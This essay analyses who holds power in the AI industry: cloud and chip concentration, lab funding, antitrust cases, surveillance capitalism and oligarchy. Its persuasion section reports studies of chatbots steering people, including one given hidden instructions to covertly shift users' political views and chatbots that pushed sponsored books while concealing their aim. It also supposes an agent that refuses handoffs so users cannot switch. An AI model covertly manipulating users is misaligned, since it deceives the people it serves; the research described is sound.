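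The other way is vertical integration, where one company owns several layers of the supply chain. This can be good for customers, because a company that owns the chip designer, the cloud and the lab needs only one profit margin, whereas three separate companies would each add their own. But an integrated company can also refuse to supply its competitors, charge them more, or favour its own products. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and also developing its own models, could use that position to "strangle" OpenAI.

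### Concentration in late 2026

Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of the $143 billion that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group data in Haranas (2026), *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. The market had grown by $43 billion in a year. The Nation (2025) had put the three companies' combined share at over two-thirds in June 2025, so their share barely changed despite the market's rapid growth.

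Market share has been shifting among the three companies, which looks like real competition, though only among them. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that cloud spending reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that Google's share was three percentage points higher than a year earlier while Amazon's was three points lower. Amazon was still the largest, with $46 billion of cloud revenue in the quarter, but Google's cloud sales had grown by 103% (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*).

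The chip market has been even more concentrated. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs in early 2024. That figure is nearly three years old and leaves out AI chips that aren't GPUs, including those Google and Amazon design. Nvidia's position is probably weaker than 98% suggests, but the company was still the world's most valuable in late 2025.

Capital spending shows how much it would cost to challenge these companies. AI Now's researchers put big tech's spending on data centres at more than $180 billion in 2024. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon together expected to spend about $300 billion in 2025. Their forecasts to investors in early 2026 implied roughly $650 billion for that year, and very few other companies could spend even a tenth of that.

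The table shows which layers the main companies hold. The percentages date from 2025, and later sales of shares will have changed them.

| Company | Chips | Cloud and data centres | Leading models | Route to customers | Main stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs its own (TPUs) | One of the big three | Gemini | Search, Android, Gmail, YouTube | Owns DeepMind; about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 |
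| Microsoft | Designs some | One of the big three | Access to OpenAI's; develops its own | Office software, Windows | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025 |
| Amazon | Designs its own (Trainium, Inferentia) | Largest of the big three | Develops its own; sells access to others' | Online shop, Alexa, cloud customers | At least $8 billion invested in Anthropic; joined OpenAI's February 2026 funding round |
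| Meta | Mainly buys | Builds for its own use | Develops its own | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Part of Scale AI, a data company |
| OpenAI | Mainly buys; deal for part of AMD | Mainly rents | GPT models | ChatGPT | Investors include Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank |
| Anthropic | Mainly uses cloud companies' chips | Mainly rents | Claude | Claude, and cloud companies' marketplaces | Investors include Google and Amazon |
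| Musk's companies | Mainly buy | SpaceX has data centres and sells cloud services | Grok | X | SpaceX took over xAI, which already owned X, in early 2026 |

Google is the only company with a strong position in every layer. OpenAI and Anthropic have leading models and many customers but mostly rent the infrastructure underneath. That may be changing, since Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud providers in the third quarter of 2026, but the list ranks companies by what customers pay them, so a lab could appear on it while running its models in someone else's data centre.

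### The case against a natural monopoly

The obvious objection to AI Now's account is that two of the three leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, are not old incumbents. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that Google looked like the natural winner in 2017 because it had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had plenty of money and computers. But two startups overtook it. Within 17 months of its founding, Elon Musk's xAI reached third place on the leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used.

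Prices have fallen too. OpenAI charged customers $10 for every million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to its o3 model, but $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5, when it came out in August 2025. Goldstein and Salib also compare GPT-4, which cost over $100 million to train, with DeepSeek's V3, a much better model whose final training run cost just over $5 million less than two years later. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research behind the model, but they reply that OpenAI's does too, and that others can now copy the method.

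They explain this with what they call fast following. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $16 million to match in four years. Capability also rises slowly with compute, so a company that spends far less than the leader can still come close. They write that railways would not have been much of a natural monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen this quickly in the nineteenth century.

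They also doubt that having the most users will give a company the best model. Social networks get more valuable as more people join, but one person's ChatGPT doesn't get much better when another person signs up. User data can still help with training, but labs now improve models mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Good problems and simulated environments are scarce, but a lab can build them without many customers. Korinek and Vipra agree that network effects are weaker in AI than on platforms, but they think customers' reluctance to switch could still protect a leader.

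Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* similarly concludes that durable market power remains hard to find after several years of investigations by regulators.

Together this is a good case against the claim that one lab must end up with the whole market for models, but a weaker case against tipping. Companies fighting to survive a shake-out also cut prices, sometimes below cost, so we would expect low prices whether or not the market is tipping. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading labs lose a lot of money, which they attribute mainly to investment in research and growth.

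How quickly rivals can catch up also depends partly on what the leading labs choose to release. AI Now's researchers note that DeepSeek is widely believed to have trained its model on outputs from one of OpenAI's models. If so, a lab that kept its best models for internal use would be harder to follow, and could meanwhile use them to speed up its own research.

Prices at one layer also don't determine prices at the next. While model prices fell, Google added AI features to its office software for businesses and raised the software's price.

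Goldstein and Salib set vertical integration aside, and they accept that chips and cloud look much more concentrated than models. Sitaraman and Narechania, the antimonopoly scholars they mainly criticise, agree. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman calls the model layer "more competitive" than chips or the cloud. The two sides' larger disagreements are about whether a competitive model layer can stay independent of the layers below it, and what governments should do now.

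An AI company could also be powerful without being a monopolist. Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario they consider plausible, in which four companies automate 6% of the world economy by 2045 and each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profits to 1% of revenue, or $100 billion each, which would be modest in an economy that size, and wealth inequality falls. Goldstein and Salib still call these companies "immensely powerful". That seems right, since each would be doing a large part of the world's work, but regulators who looked only at prices and profits would find nothing wrong.

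Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this kind of power private governance. A provider's terms of service can determine what research people may do with a model or whether a business loses its account. He thinks the risk is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. Competition among models mainly makes providers easier to replace, and it does this less than it appears to if the competing models all run on the same cloud.

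### How dependent are the labs?

Antimonopoly writers respond to the success of OpenAI and Anthropic by pointing to the companies that finance and host them. *Artificial Power* lists the key players as Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI "(backed by Microsoft)" and Anthropic "(backed by Amazon and Google)", and concludes that not much has changed. But if every successful newcomer counts as an extension of its investors, no newcomer could ever be evidence against the theory. "Backed by" might mean that investors receive a share of a company's income or that they control its decisions, and it helps to distinguish the two.

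The reply is convincing about income. AI Now's researchers report that, as of spring 2025, Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Goldstein and Salib expected that revenue to exceed $13 billion in 2025, which would make Microsoft's share at least $2.6 billion, not counting any profit from its OpenAI shares or its cloud business. Google and Amazon gain if Anthropic does well, and Amazon now also gains if OpenAI does well.

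But while big tech as a group gains whichever lab wins, each company's gain depends on the winner. Microsoft would gain much more from OpenAI winning than from Google winning, Google has no comparable stake in OpenAI, and Meta would gain little if either OpenAI or Anthropic won. Among the companies in the table, Amazon comes closest to having backed every lab, and it hasn't produced a leading model of its own. These companies compete hard with each other, so a dollar that moves from Google to Microsoft doesn't give big tech more power over anyone else.

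The evidence for control is weaker. All the stakes are minority stakes, and Goldstein and Salib observe that Microsoft and OpenAI clash as often as they cooperate. AI Now's researchers themselves describe a move from exclusive partnerships towards "mutual dependence". In early 2025 Microsoft could effectively block OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional for-profit company, and OpenAI's board could trigger a clause to keep its most advanced technology from Microsoft.

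OpenAI restructured in October 2025 with Microsoft's agreement. Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the shares, and OpenAI's non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint the board. Microsoft had enough power to demand a large stake but not enough to stop the change or take over. OpenAI was also harder for Microsoft to threaten because it had begun to get computing from Oracle and others.

Losing one supplier would still be serious, because a lab can't quickly replace a large share of its computing when chips are scarce, and the three biggest clouds all belong to companies that sell their own AI. CoreWeave shows how hard it is to become an independent supplier. When it went public in 2025, its filings disclosed that it had heavy debts and depended almost entirely on big tech customers such as Microsoft, which it was supposed to be competing with.

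OpenAI or Anthropic would mostly stop depending on the big three if it owned enough data centres to train and run its models. That would weaken AI Now's claim about the incumbents but not necessarily its wider worry, because a lab with its own infrastructure would look a lot like another Google. Korinek and Vipra take xAI's rise as evidence that the market is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", but one of the world's richest people joining the leaders does little to spread power out.

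### Influence over research

Companies that control compute can also influence what scientists study. Korinek and Vipra cite figures showing that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022. High salaries are one reason, but many researchers also want to work on the most advanced models, which few universities can afford to train. As a result, new companies often have to pay a premium to hire experienced people away from the leaders.

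AI Now's researchers add that corporate labs dominate the field's leading conferences. They think the belief that bigger models are better spread partly because it suited the companies with the most computers. Larger models did perform much better, so commercial interest can't fully explain why the belief spread. It may better explain why other approaches got less attention.

University researchers can still study smaller models, more efficient methods and the effects of AI on its users. Marciniak is more concerned that they may be unable to check companies' claims about the largest systems. Cloud companies give some researchers free computing, which makes their work possible but may steer it towards subjects that suit the provider. A scientist who relies on a company's computers to evaluate that company's model is in an awkward position, even if nobody applies pressure.

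### Proposals and court cases

Sitaraman wants to apply to AI the American law of networks, platforms and utilities, which developed around industries such as railways and electricity. This law has three main tools. Structural separation bars a company from owning certain layers of the AI industry at the same time. Equal-access rules require an infrastructure owner to serve all customers, including its competitors, on similar terms. Interoperability rules make it easier to switch providers. He would also add a public cloud, so that governments would not have to rely on a few private suppliers.

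The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests a broader form of separation. It would keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude) or make big tech companies sell their cloud businesses. It also raises the possibility of stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* likewise aims to restructure the industry's layers around its "chokepoints".

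Goldstein and Salib object most to utility regulation, under which officials would set prices and quality for a dominant company. Because even experts disagree about how AI will develop, Goldstein and Salib would rather let many companies make large bets and see which succeed. They also draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's Nobel-winning work on growth, which suggests that innovation is greatest when companies face real competition but can still profit for a while from being ahead. This is a strong objection to fixing the price or design of a model, but it applies much less to a rule that Amazon must rent computing to Anthropic on the same terms as to its own developers.

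Strict separation has risks. Google's chips compete with Nvidia's, and Google developed them because it also runs data centres and trains models. A rule that barred cloud companies from designing chips could leave Nvidia with fewer competitors. If cloud companies had been barred from investing in labs, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to find tens of billions of dollars elsewhere, and Google might have faced less competition. Equal access seems safer to try first, though regulators would have to detect subtle favouritism, such as giving some customers the newest chips before others.

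Two American cases tested whether courts would break up big tech under existing law. In one, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. AI Now took OpenAI's interest in buying Chrome as evidence that even a leading AI lab needs big tech's help to reach people.

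In September 2025 Mehta let Google keep Chrome. He banned exclusive distribution contracts, including for the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He went no further partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. The AI Now Institute objected that he had failed to examine the broader AI market and the effects of consolidated power.

The Federal Trade Commission wanted to reverse Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 another judge, James Boasberg, ruled that the agency had not proved Meta still held a monopoly in social networking, because Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. The government appealed against both rulings in early 2026.

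*Artificial Power* had counted the cases against Google and Meta among "major legal wins" a few months before these decisions. The outcomes suggest that existing law is poorly suited to what AI Now wants. Both cases began in 2020, and by the time the judges ruled, new products had changed the markets. Each judge treated new competition as a reason for restraint. A court counts a chatbot company as a competitor even if it rents its computers from Google's rivals, while AI Now sees such a company as weak evidence that power has spread. A separation rule in a new law would avoid the problem because nobody would have to prove a monopoly first, but it would need a majority in Congress, where the companies have a good deal of influence.

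### Whom this account puts first

Google has the most power on this account, although AI Now doesn't publish a ranking of companies. Google can train a leading model on its own chips, in its own data centres, and offer it to people who already use its search engine and email. Microsoft and Amazon come next because other companies need their clouds, and Nvidia is near them because nearly everyone needs its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rank lower as long as they have to rent computing power, however good their models are. Acemoglu and Johnson's theory implies nearly the reverse order, with the head of a lab ranking above the company that supplies its chips.

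This account treats governments mostly as customers and helpers that provide contracts, land and tax breaks. AI Now often refers to "tech oligarchs", but its explanation of how power concentrates depends on companies' assets and hardly at all on their shareholders. Google would have the same hold over its part of the industry if pension funds owned all its shares.

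## Critics of surveillance capitalism: power lies in knowing and steering people

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist who taught at Harvard Business School, also focuses on Google, but mainly because of what it knows about people. Her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* popularised the term for a business model that takes personal data, predicts behaviour from it and sells the predictions. She argues that companies using this model have learned to steer people as well as watch them, and that this threatens democracy.

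Her argument depends on the claims that data gives a company a lasting lead and that a company that can predict people's behaviour can also control it. Researchers have learned a lot about the second claim since 2025 by having AI systems try to persuade tens of thousands of people.

### Following one person's data

Zuboff traces the business model to Google in the early 2000s. The company had been using records of people's searches to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash, its investors wanted profits, so it began using those records to predict which ads each person would click. According to Zuboff, Google's revenue had grown 3,590% by the time it went public in 2004. Facebook and many other companies later adopted the model.

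An invented user shows how it works. Elena uses a free map app to get to the park where she runs.

1. The company records more than it needs. To give directions, the app has to know where Elena is and where she is going. It also records how fast she moves, which shops she stops at and what she searches for afterwards. Zuboff calls this extra data "behavioural surplus".
2. An AI system turns the records into a prediction. It compares Elena with millions of other users and estimates that she will soon want new running shoes.
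3. The company sells the prediction. A shoe shop doesn't need to see Elena's records, because it is paying for the chance to show an ad to someone likely to buy. In an interview with The Markup, Zuboff called these "human futures markets" and compared them to futures markets in wheat or oil.
4. The company helps the prediction come true. It could send Elena a message about the shop as she runs past, or suggest a route that goes by the door.

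Suppose the shop makes $40 on each pair of shoes. If an ad makes a random person 0.1 percentage points more likely to buy, showing it is worth 4 cents to the shop. If Elena's records show that the same ad would make her 1 point more likely to buy, it is worth 40 cents, and if good timing raises that to 2 points, it is worth 80 cents. Knowing and steering Elena has made her attention 20 times more valuable, although the ad still changes nothing 98 times out of 100. A company can get very rich by influencing people slightly, so its profits are poor evidence that it controls them.

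In *The Surveillance Business*, a review of Zuboff's book, Rob Lucas adds that total control wouldn't even be profitable. People have limited incomes, so every sale a company guaranteed to one advertiser would leave less money for the others to compete for.

Zuboff thinks competition pushes companies towards controlling people's behaviour. Advertisers pay more for better predictions, so companies collect more data, then more kinds of data, and finally start to influence behaviour, because it is easiest to predict when they have helped to cause it. One of her main examples is Pokémon Go, a game that began inside Google. Businesses such as McDonald's paid for visits from players, and the game used rewards to draw players there. She also cites a Facebook document, reported on by The Australian in 2017, in which the company described to advertisers how it could detect when young people felt "stressed"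 or "useless". Facebook denied using its data this way.

### Who knows, and who decides

Zuboff calls the result "epistemic inequality", a gap between what people can know and what others can know about them. She breaks it down into three questions: who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who gets to decide.

A European court case shows how the questions differ. Long after the Spanish lawyer Mario Costeja González had resolved a foreclosure on his home, a Google search for his name still led to the notice. Google held the information and decided who else would find it. In 2014 the European Court of Justice gave people a right to have such links removed in some cases. The court settled who would decide, and it moved some of those decisions from Google to individuals.

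Zuboff has called the companies' control of knowledge an "epistemic coup", using "coup" much more broadly than to mean an illegal seizure of government. But the Costeja case suggests that democracies can take back some of this power when they try. Zuboff (2022) seems to agree in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, where she writes that surveillance capitalism is "what happened when US democracy stood down".

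### AI, advertising and the state

In an interview with El País in December 2025, Zuboff described AI as a continuation of surveillance capitalism. She called Donald Trump's inauguration that January a "marriage" between Trump and technology leaders, and warned of "fusion scenarios" in which corporate and state surveillance join.

Her claim about AI fits chatbots that carry advertising. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, point out that AI models are expensive to train and run, and that their use is growing faster than revenue. Major companies are now experimenting with sponsored content, though they once called advertising in chats "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". Google turned to targeted advertising under similar financial pressure.

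The claim fits other AI businesses less well. A developer that sells a programming tool by subscription uses data mainly to teach a model general skills, and has no particular need to predict what any one customer will do next or to sell that prediction.

Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025) describes two readings of Trump's inauguration, where Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology billionaires stood near him. Some people saw economic and political power merging, while others thought that the Republican Party had tamed the billionaires, who had come to show deference.

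Elena's privacy would suffer under either reading, but the two readings rank the threats to it differently. If officials can get a company's data whenever they want it, they have more power than the company. The writer Cory Doctorow gives an example in a thread that Boing Boing (2020) republished. Apple alone decides which apps can run on iPhones, a control it created for its own reasons. When the Chinese government noticed this, it ordered Apple to remove apps that protected people's privacy from the state.

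### Does data keep a company ahead?

The usual argument is that more users produce more data, more data improves the predictions, and better predictions bring in money to attract more users.

Evgeny Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, argues that Zuboff exaggerates how much of Google's profit comes from user data. He compares Google with Spotify, which also records what users do and shows ads to those who don't pay. Spotify spent about $10 billion on music licences between 2006 and 2018. In 2020 it lost $810 million, while Google's parent company earned $41 billion. Morozov thinks the crucial difference is that Google doesn't pay for the web pages it indexes.

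This explains why search is profitable, but it is a weaker explanation of why Google has most of the market. Competitors can also index web pages without paying, and Morozov himself says a rich enough company could build the technology. It is harder to get records of what billions of people searched for and which results they clicked. Judge Mehta evidently thought such data mattered, since he ordered Google to share some of it with competitors.

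User data has mattered less for building AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic had no search engine or social network when they started, and they trained their models largely on text scraped from the web. That text gives no company much of a lasting lead while others can scrape it too. If developers have to buy licences instead, data will give a bigger advantage to companies with money, rather than to those with users. Developers can also train on synthetic data generated by AI systems. Competitors may also gain some of a leading company's advantage by training on its model's answers, as DeepSeek is believed to have done.

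Personal agents could make user data valuable again. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, both launched in 2026, work through accounts that users connect to them. An agent that could read Elena's email, calendar and bank statements would have far more data about her than a map app does. Its maker could also justify this access, since the agent couldn't book her a dentist's appointment without seeing her calendar. Zuboff's distinction between data that a service needs and surplus data is hard to apply to a general assistant, which might need almost anything. Lucas had already objected that the distinction was unclear for Google, because the same search records can improve results and target ads.

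Replacing an agent that knows Elena well would perhaps be only slightly annoying. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) needed people to switch to a new chatbot, so they asked participants who already used AI to have their usual model write a handoff document that would let the new chatbot take over their existing preferences. If such a document works well enough, knowing a user gives a company only a temporary lead. A company could protect that lead by making its agent refuse to write one, which is a reason to apply the antimonopoly writers' interoperability rules to agents.

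### How far can AI steer people?

If a company's power over people comes from knowing them, a chatbot should be much more persuasive when it has information about the person it is talking to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this as part of three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK talked with AI models about political issues. The models tried to change each person's opinion, which the researchers measured on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

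Giving the models personal information, such as the participant's existing opinion and the reasons for it, added only 0.43 points on average. The experiments tried three ways of using this information, including training on it, and none added as much as 1 point. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Google might gain more from personal information, since it has far more of it about its users than these models had.

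Persuasive skill isn't limited to large companies either. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose a small open-weight model's replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a much larger OpenAI model's.

AI can now beat very good human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. AI still changed opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. However, when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than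 debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, which doesn't require special insight into the other person.

Zuboff is more interested in what people do than in what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether people signed real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, conversations with AI that averaged seven minutes raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. Different approaches worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and the researchers had paid everyone to have the conversation.

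That payment matters because a company can't normally make people sit through an argument. Velez and colleagues studied what happens when people don't have to. They recruited registered voters in three American states to use a custom-built chatbot for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

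Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's opinions typically vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the estimated shift was 21 percentage points from the open conversation and 1 point from the hidden persuasion, whose true effect could easily be zero.

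The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Brief mentions had little effect on the people who saw them. Participants in the group rated the chatbot as more biased than people using an ordinary chatbot did, and they were less willing to keep using it.

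A determined company might have a larger effect if it trained a model to persuade, or had it draw on biased sources, and continued for years. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election. But a company that tried harder to persuade people would be easier to catch, and Velez and colleagues expect hidden persuasion to be weaker still on issues where people have firmer opinions. They also cite Anthropic's finding that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, were about elections or voting.

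Steering works much better in shopping, which is closer to the business Zuboff describes. Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book they would receive afterwards. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The last column of the table shows how well participants identified the promoted books, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

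| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books and hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

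Showing sponsored books first made little difference to how often participants chose them, but a chatbot that recommended them nearly tripled the rate seen with search. Labels and a warning didn't reduce the chatbot's effect by a statistically significant amount. When the chatbot hid its aim, it was less effective, but participants still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as with search. Participants seemed content with their choices. When offered $1 instead of the book, those persuaded by a chatbot kept their book about as often as the others, although about 5 percentage points fewer did so once they learned what had happened.

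These were small decisions, and people would presumably be more careful about a mortgage. But a shopping assistant doesn't need to wait for a chance to influence its users, because they have come for a recommendation and often don't have a strong preference. Warnings may help more in politics, where people have views to defend. Orchinik and Rand (2026) found in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that participants were harder for an AI to persuade if they first saw a general warning.

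The experiments support a weaker claim than Zuboff's. A company can change many small decisions when people come to it for advice, and most of those people won't notice. It needs their attention and trust more than a detailed file on each person. Agents may remove even the need to persuade people. If Elena tells an agent to order running shoes, a company only has to influence which pair the agent picks.

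### Surveillance or monopoly?

Doctorow shares Zuboff's alarm but thinks she gives big tech "far too much credit" by believing it has built something like a "mind-control ray". In his view, the power comes from monopoly. If the dominant search engine gives wrong answers, people will believe them because they have nowhere else to look. When an industry shrinks to four or five companies, they can easily agree on the policies they want and have the money to pursue them. They can also lock customers in, as Apple does with the iPhone.

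Doctorow's explanation fits the political experiments better. Many companies could build a persuasive chatbot, but very few have a billion people asking them questions. His explanation fits the shopping experiment less well, because all five models tested, each from a different developer, steered people about equally well. A small online shop could rent one of these models to steer its own customers, so breaking up the largest companies wouldn't stop the practice.

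Zuboff's account also contains a good answer to Doctorow, which is that competition drives surveillance. If a court split Google into three advertising companies, each would still want better predictions than the other two, and together they might collect more data than Google does now. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, thinks that both surveillance and monopoly are to blame. That seems right, and a government could both limit what companies collect and break them up.

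Lucas and Morozov object instead that Zuboff has mistaken ordinary capitalism for a new kind. Lucas points out that advertising is a cost to the companies that buy it, so Google and Facebook depend on profits made elsewhere. This limits how far they can drive the whole economy. He also notes that in the 1970s the American company TRW was already gathering data on tens of millions of consumers to sell to lenders. Morozov complains that Zuboff would be satisfied if Google dropped advertising and charged for searches, even though that would leave its hold over the world's information intact. Breckenridge (2020) doubts that anyone could demonstrate her "colossal claims" about the overthrow of democracy and capitalism.

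These are good reasons to doubt that surveillance capitalism has replaced an older economic system. They matter less to the question of power, because a practice can be dangerous without being new, and Lucas himself accepts that Zuboff's term "identifies something real".

His more serious criticism is that she neglected the state. People can ignore an ad, but not a police force that uses the same data to track protesters. He thinks the strongest reasons for worry come from the long history of cooperation between companies and intelligence agencies, in which the American state often took the lead. Zuboff partly addresses this in her fusion scenarios, which include the state, though mostly as a partner in a system that companies built.

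### Google and Meta ahead of the labs

Zuboff clearly sees companies as the main concentrators of power. In her 2022 paper, she names Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft as the giants of surveillance capitalism. Her argument that power comes from knowing and steering people implies that Google and Meta lead this group, because they watch a huge number of people and make most of their money from advertising. Meta therefore ranks much higher than in AI Now's account, where its lack of a cloud business counts against it. Nvidia has almost no power of this kind, since it sells chips without observing the people whose data the chips process.

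OpenAI and Anthropic rank below the advertising companies for now. They would rise quickly if people let AI agents manage their money and correspondence, and even faster if the labs sold other companies influence over what those agents choose.

Zuboff described governments mainly as institutions that failed to act in response to the companies in her earlier work, and as the companies' partners in her 2025 interview. But a government that obtained the companies' data would have their knowledge as well as police and prisons, which no company has. Her theory therefore gives people a strong reason to fear the state, even though its main concern is the companies that collect the data.

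## Writers on oligarchy: power lies with the owners

AI Now and Zuboff mostly name companies, while writers on oligarchy name people such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. They do so because a fortune can outlast the company that produced it, and its owner can spend it on politics without asking a board. Founders also still control their companies in much of the technology industry. Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025) that these companies grew enormously without having to become more accountable. She told an event at Harvard Kennedy School that "antitrust is not personal". A court can split up a company and leave its founder as rich as before.

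### Oligarchs, elites and monopolists

Cohen starts from a definition by the political scientist Jeffrey Winters. In his 2011 book *Oligarchy*, Winters defines oligarchs as people who control enough wealth to protect or increase that wealth and their social position by political means.

In FORO's *Beyond Elites* (2025), Winters distinguishes oligarchs from elites by the source of their power. He counts Martin Luther King among the elites because King's power came from the admiration of millions. Voters can replace a politician who disappoints them, but oligarchs don't owe their position to votes. A billionaire who wins an election is both an oligarch and a member of the elite.

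Winters calls the main political goal of oligarchs "wealth defence". Cohen explains that Winters's four types of oligarchy differ partly in who defends the wealth. Warlords use force themselves. In a ruling oligarchy, the rich govern together. In a sultanistic one, a single ruler protects the other oligarchs' fortunes, as Suharto did in Indonesia. In a civil oligarchy, such as the United States, courts protect property, so the rich mainly fight over taxes. Winters says they employ an industry of lawyers, accountants and lobbyists in that fight, and cites estimates that $30 trillion to $40 trillion sits offshore.

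Market power, by contrast, is a company's ability to set prices or keep competitors out. Suppose a founder sells a search company to a group of pension funds for $50 billion. The company can still overcharge advertisers, so its market power hasn't changed. The founder no longer has any say over search but has $50 billion to spend on politics.

Other writers define oligarchy differently. The Jakarta Post's *The World According to the Oligarchs* (2025) bases classical oligarchy on monopoly power, which would make a company's market share essential to the definition. Fortune (2022) follows Aristotle in connecting the word with rule, and concludes that AI industry leaders are not oligarchs because they show no collective interest in ruling directly. Cohen applies "tech oligarch" to people who have both extreme wealth and control of infrastructure that everyone else uses. Acemoglu and Johnson's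 "vision oligarchy" does not require a fortune.

| What makes someone an oligarch | Founder who sold up for $50 billion | Head of a lab with a small stake | Founder who still controls a platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth they can use in politics (Winters) | Yes | Only if rich enough | Yes |
| Wealth and control of infrastructure (Cohen) | No | Probably not | Yes |
| A large say over technology (Acemoglu and Johnson) | Only if people listen | Yes | Yes |
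| Direct rule (Fortune) | No | No | Only if they also govern |

Winters's definition is the easiest to apply because wealth is measurable, at least roughly. He told Democracy Now! in 2026 that the average member of the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans, has 140,000 times the wealth of the median American. He puts the gap between the wealthiest Roman senators and an ordinary Roman at about 16,000 to one. But neither ratio measures how much the money can achieve. *Making Sense of Oligarchy* (2026) objects that Winters can't explain oligarchy in today's democracies because he misses how closely it depends on capitalism.

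### From an invention to political power

Mordecai Kurz, an economist who has taught at Stanford since 1961, supplies much of that missing connection. He had argued for several years that innovation leads to market power, then to wealth, and finally to political power. His book *Private Power and Democracy's Decline*, published in May 2026, continues that argument.

An innovator starts with patents, trade secrets and practical experience that competitors lack. In *Market Power Is Permanent, and Technological Competition Does Not Remove It*, Kurz (2023) argues that the resulting market power is substantial and lasting, although economists have usually accepted it as a small and temporary drawback of progress. Companies add new patents to old ones, tie their products together and buy possible competitors. Microsoft bought 237 companies between 1987 and 2020, and Google bought 236 between 2001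 and 2020. Young companies agree to sell because they could lose everything by competing with a much larger company.

Market power then becomes wealth. A company that can charge well above its costs earns monopoly profits. Investors pay for the future profits they expect when they buy its shares, so a founder can become a billionaire in a few years, which would be impossible by saving.

Kurz measures this "monopoly wealth" by taking the market value of a company's shares and debts and subtracting the capital it uses. For example, a company with shares worth $900 billion, debts of $100 billion, and buildings and equipment worth $250 billion has $750 billion of monopoly wealth. His earlier paper *On the Formation of Capital and Wealth* found that the total rose from slightly below zero in 1974 to $24 trillion in 2015, equal to 82% of the value of the stock market. Kurz (2024), in *How Capitalism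 Became a Threat to Democracy*, gives a figure of 75% for 2019. He also estimates that monopoly profits have reached about 25% of corporate income, compared with 31% in the Gilded Age, the period of great American industrial fortunes before the First World War.

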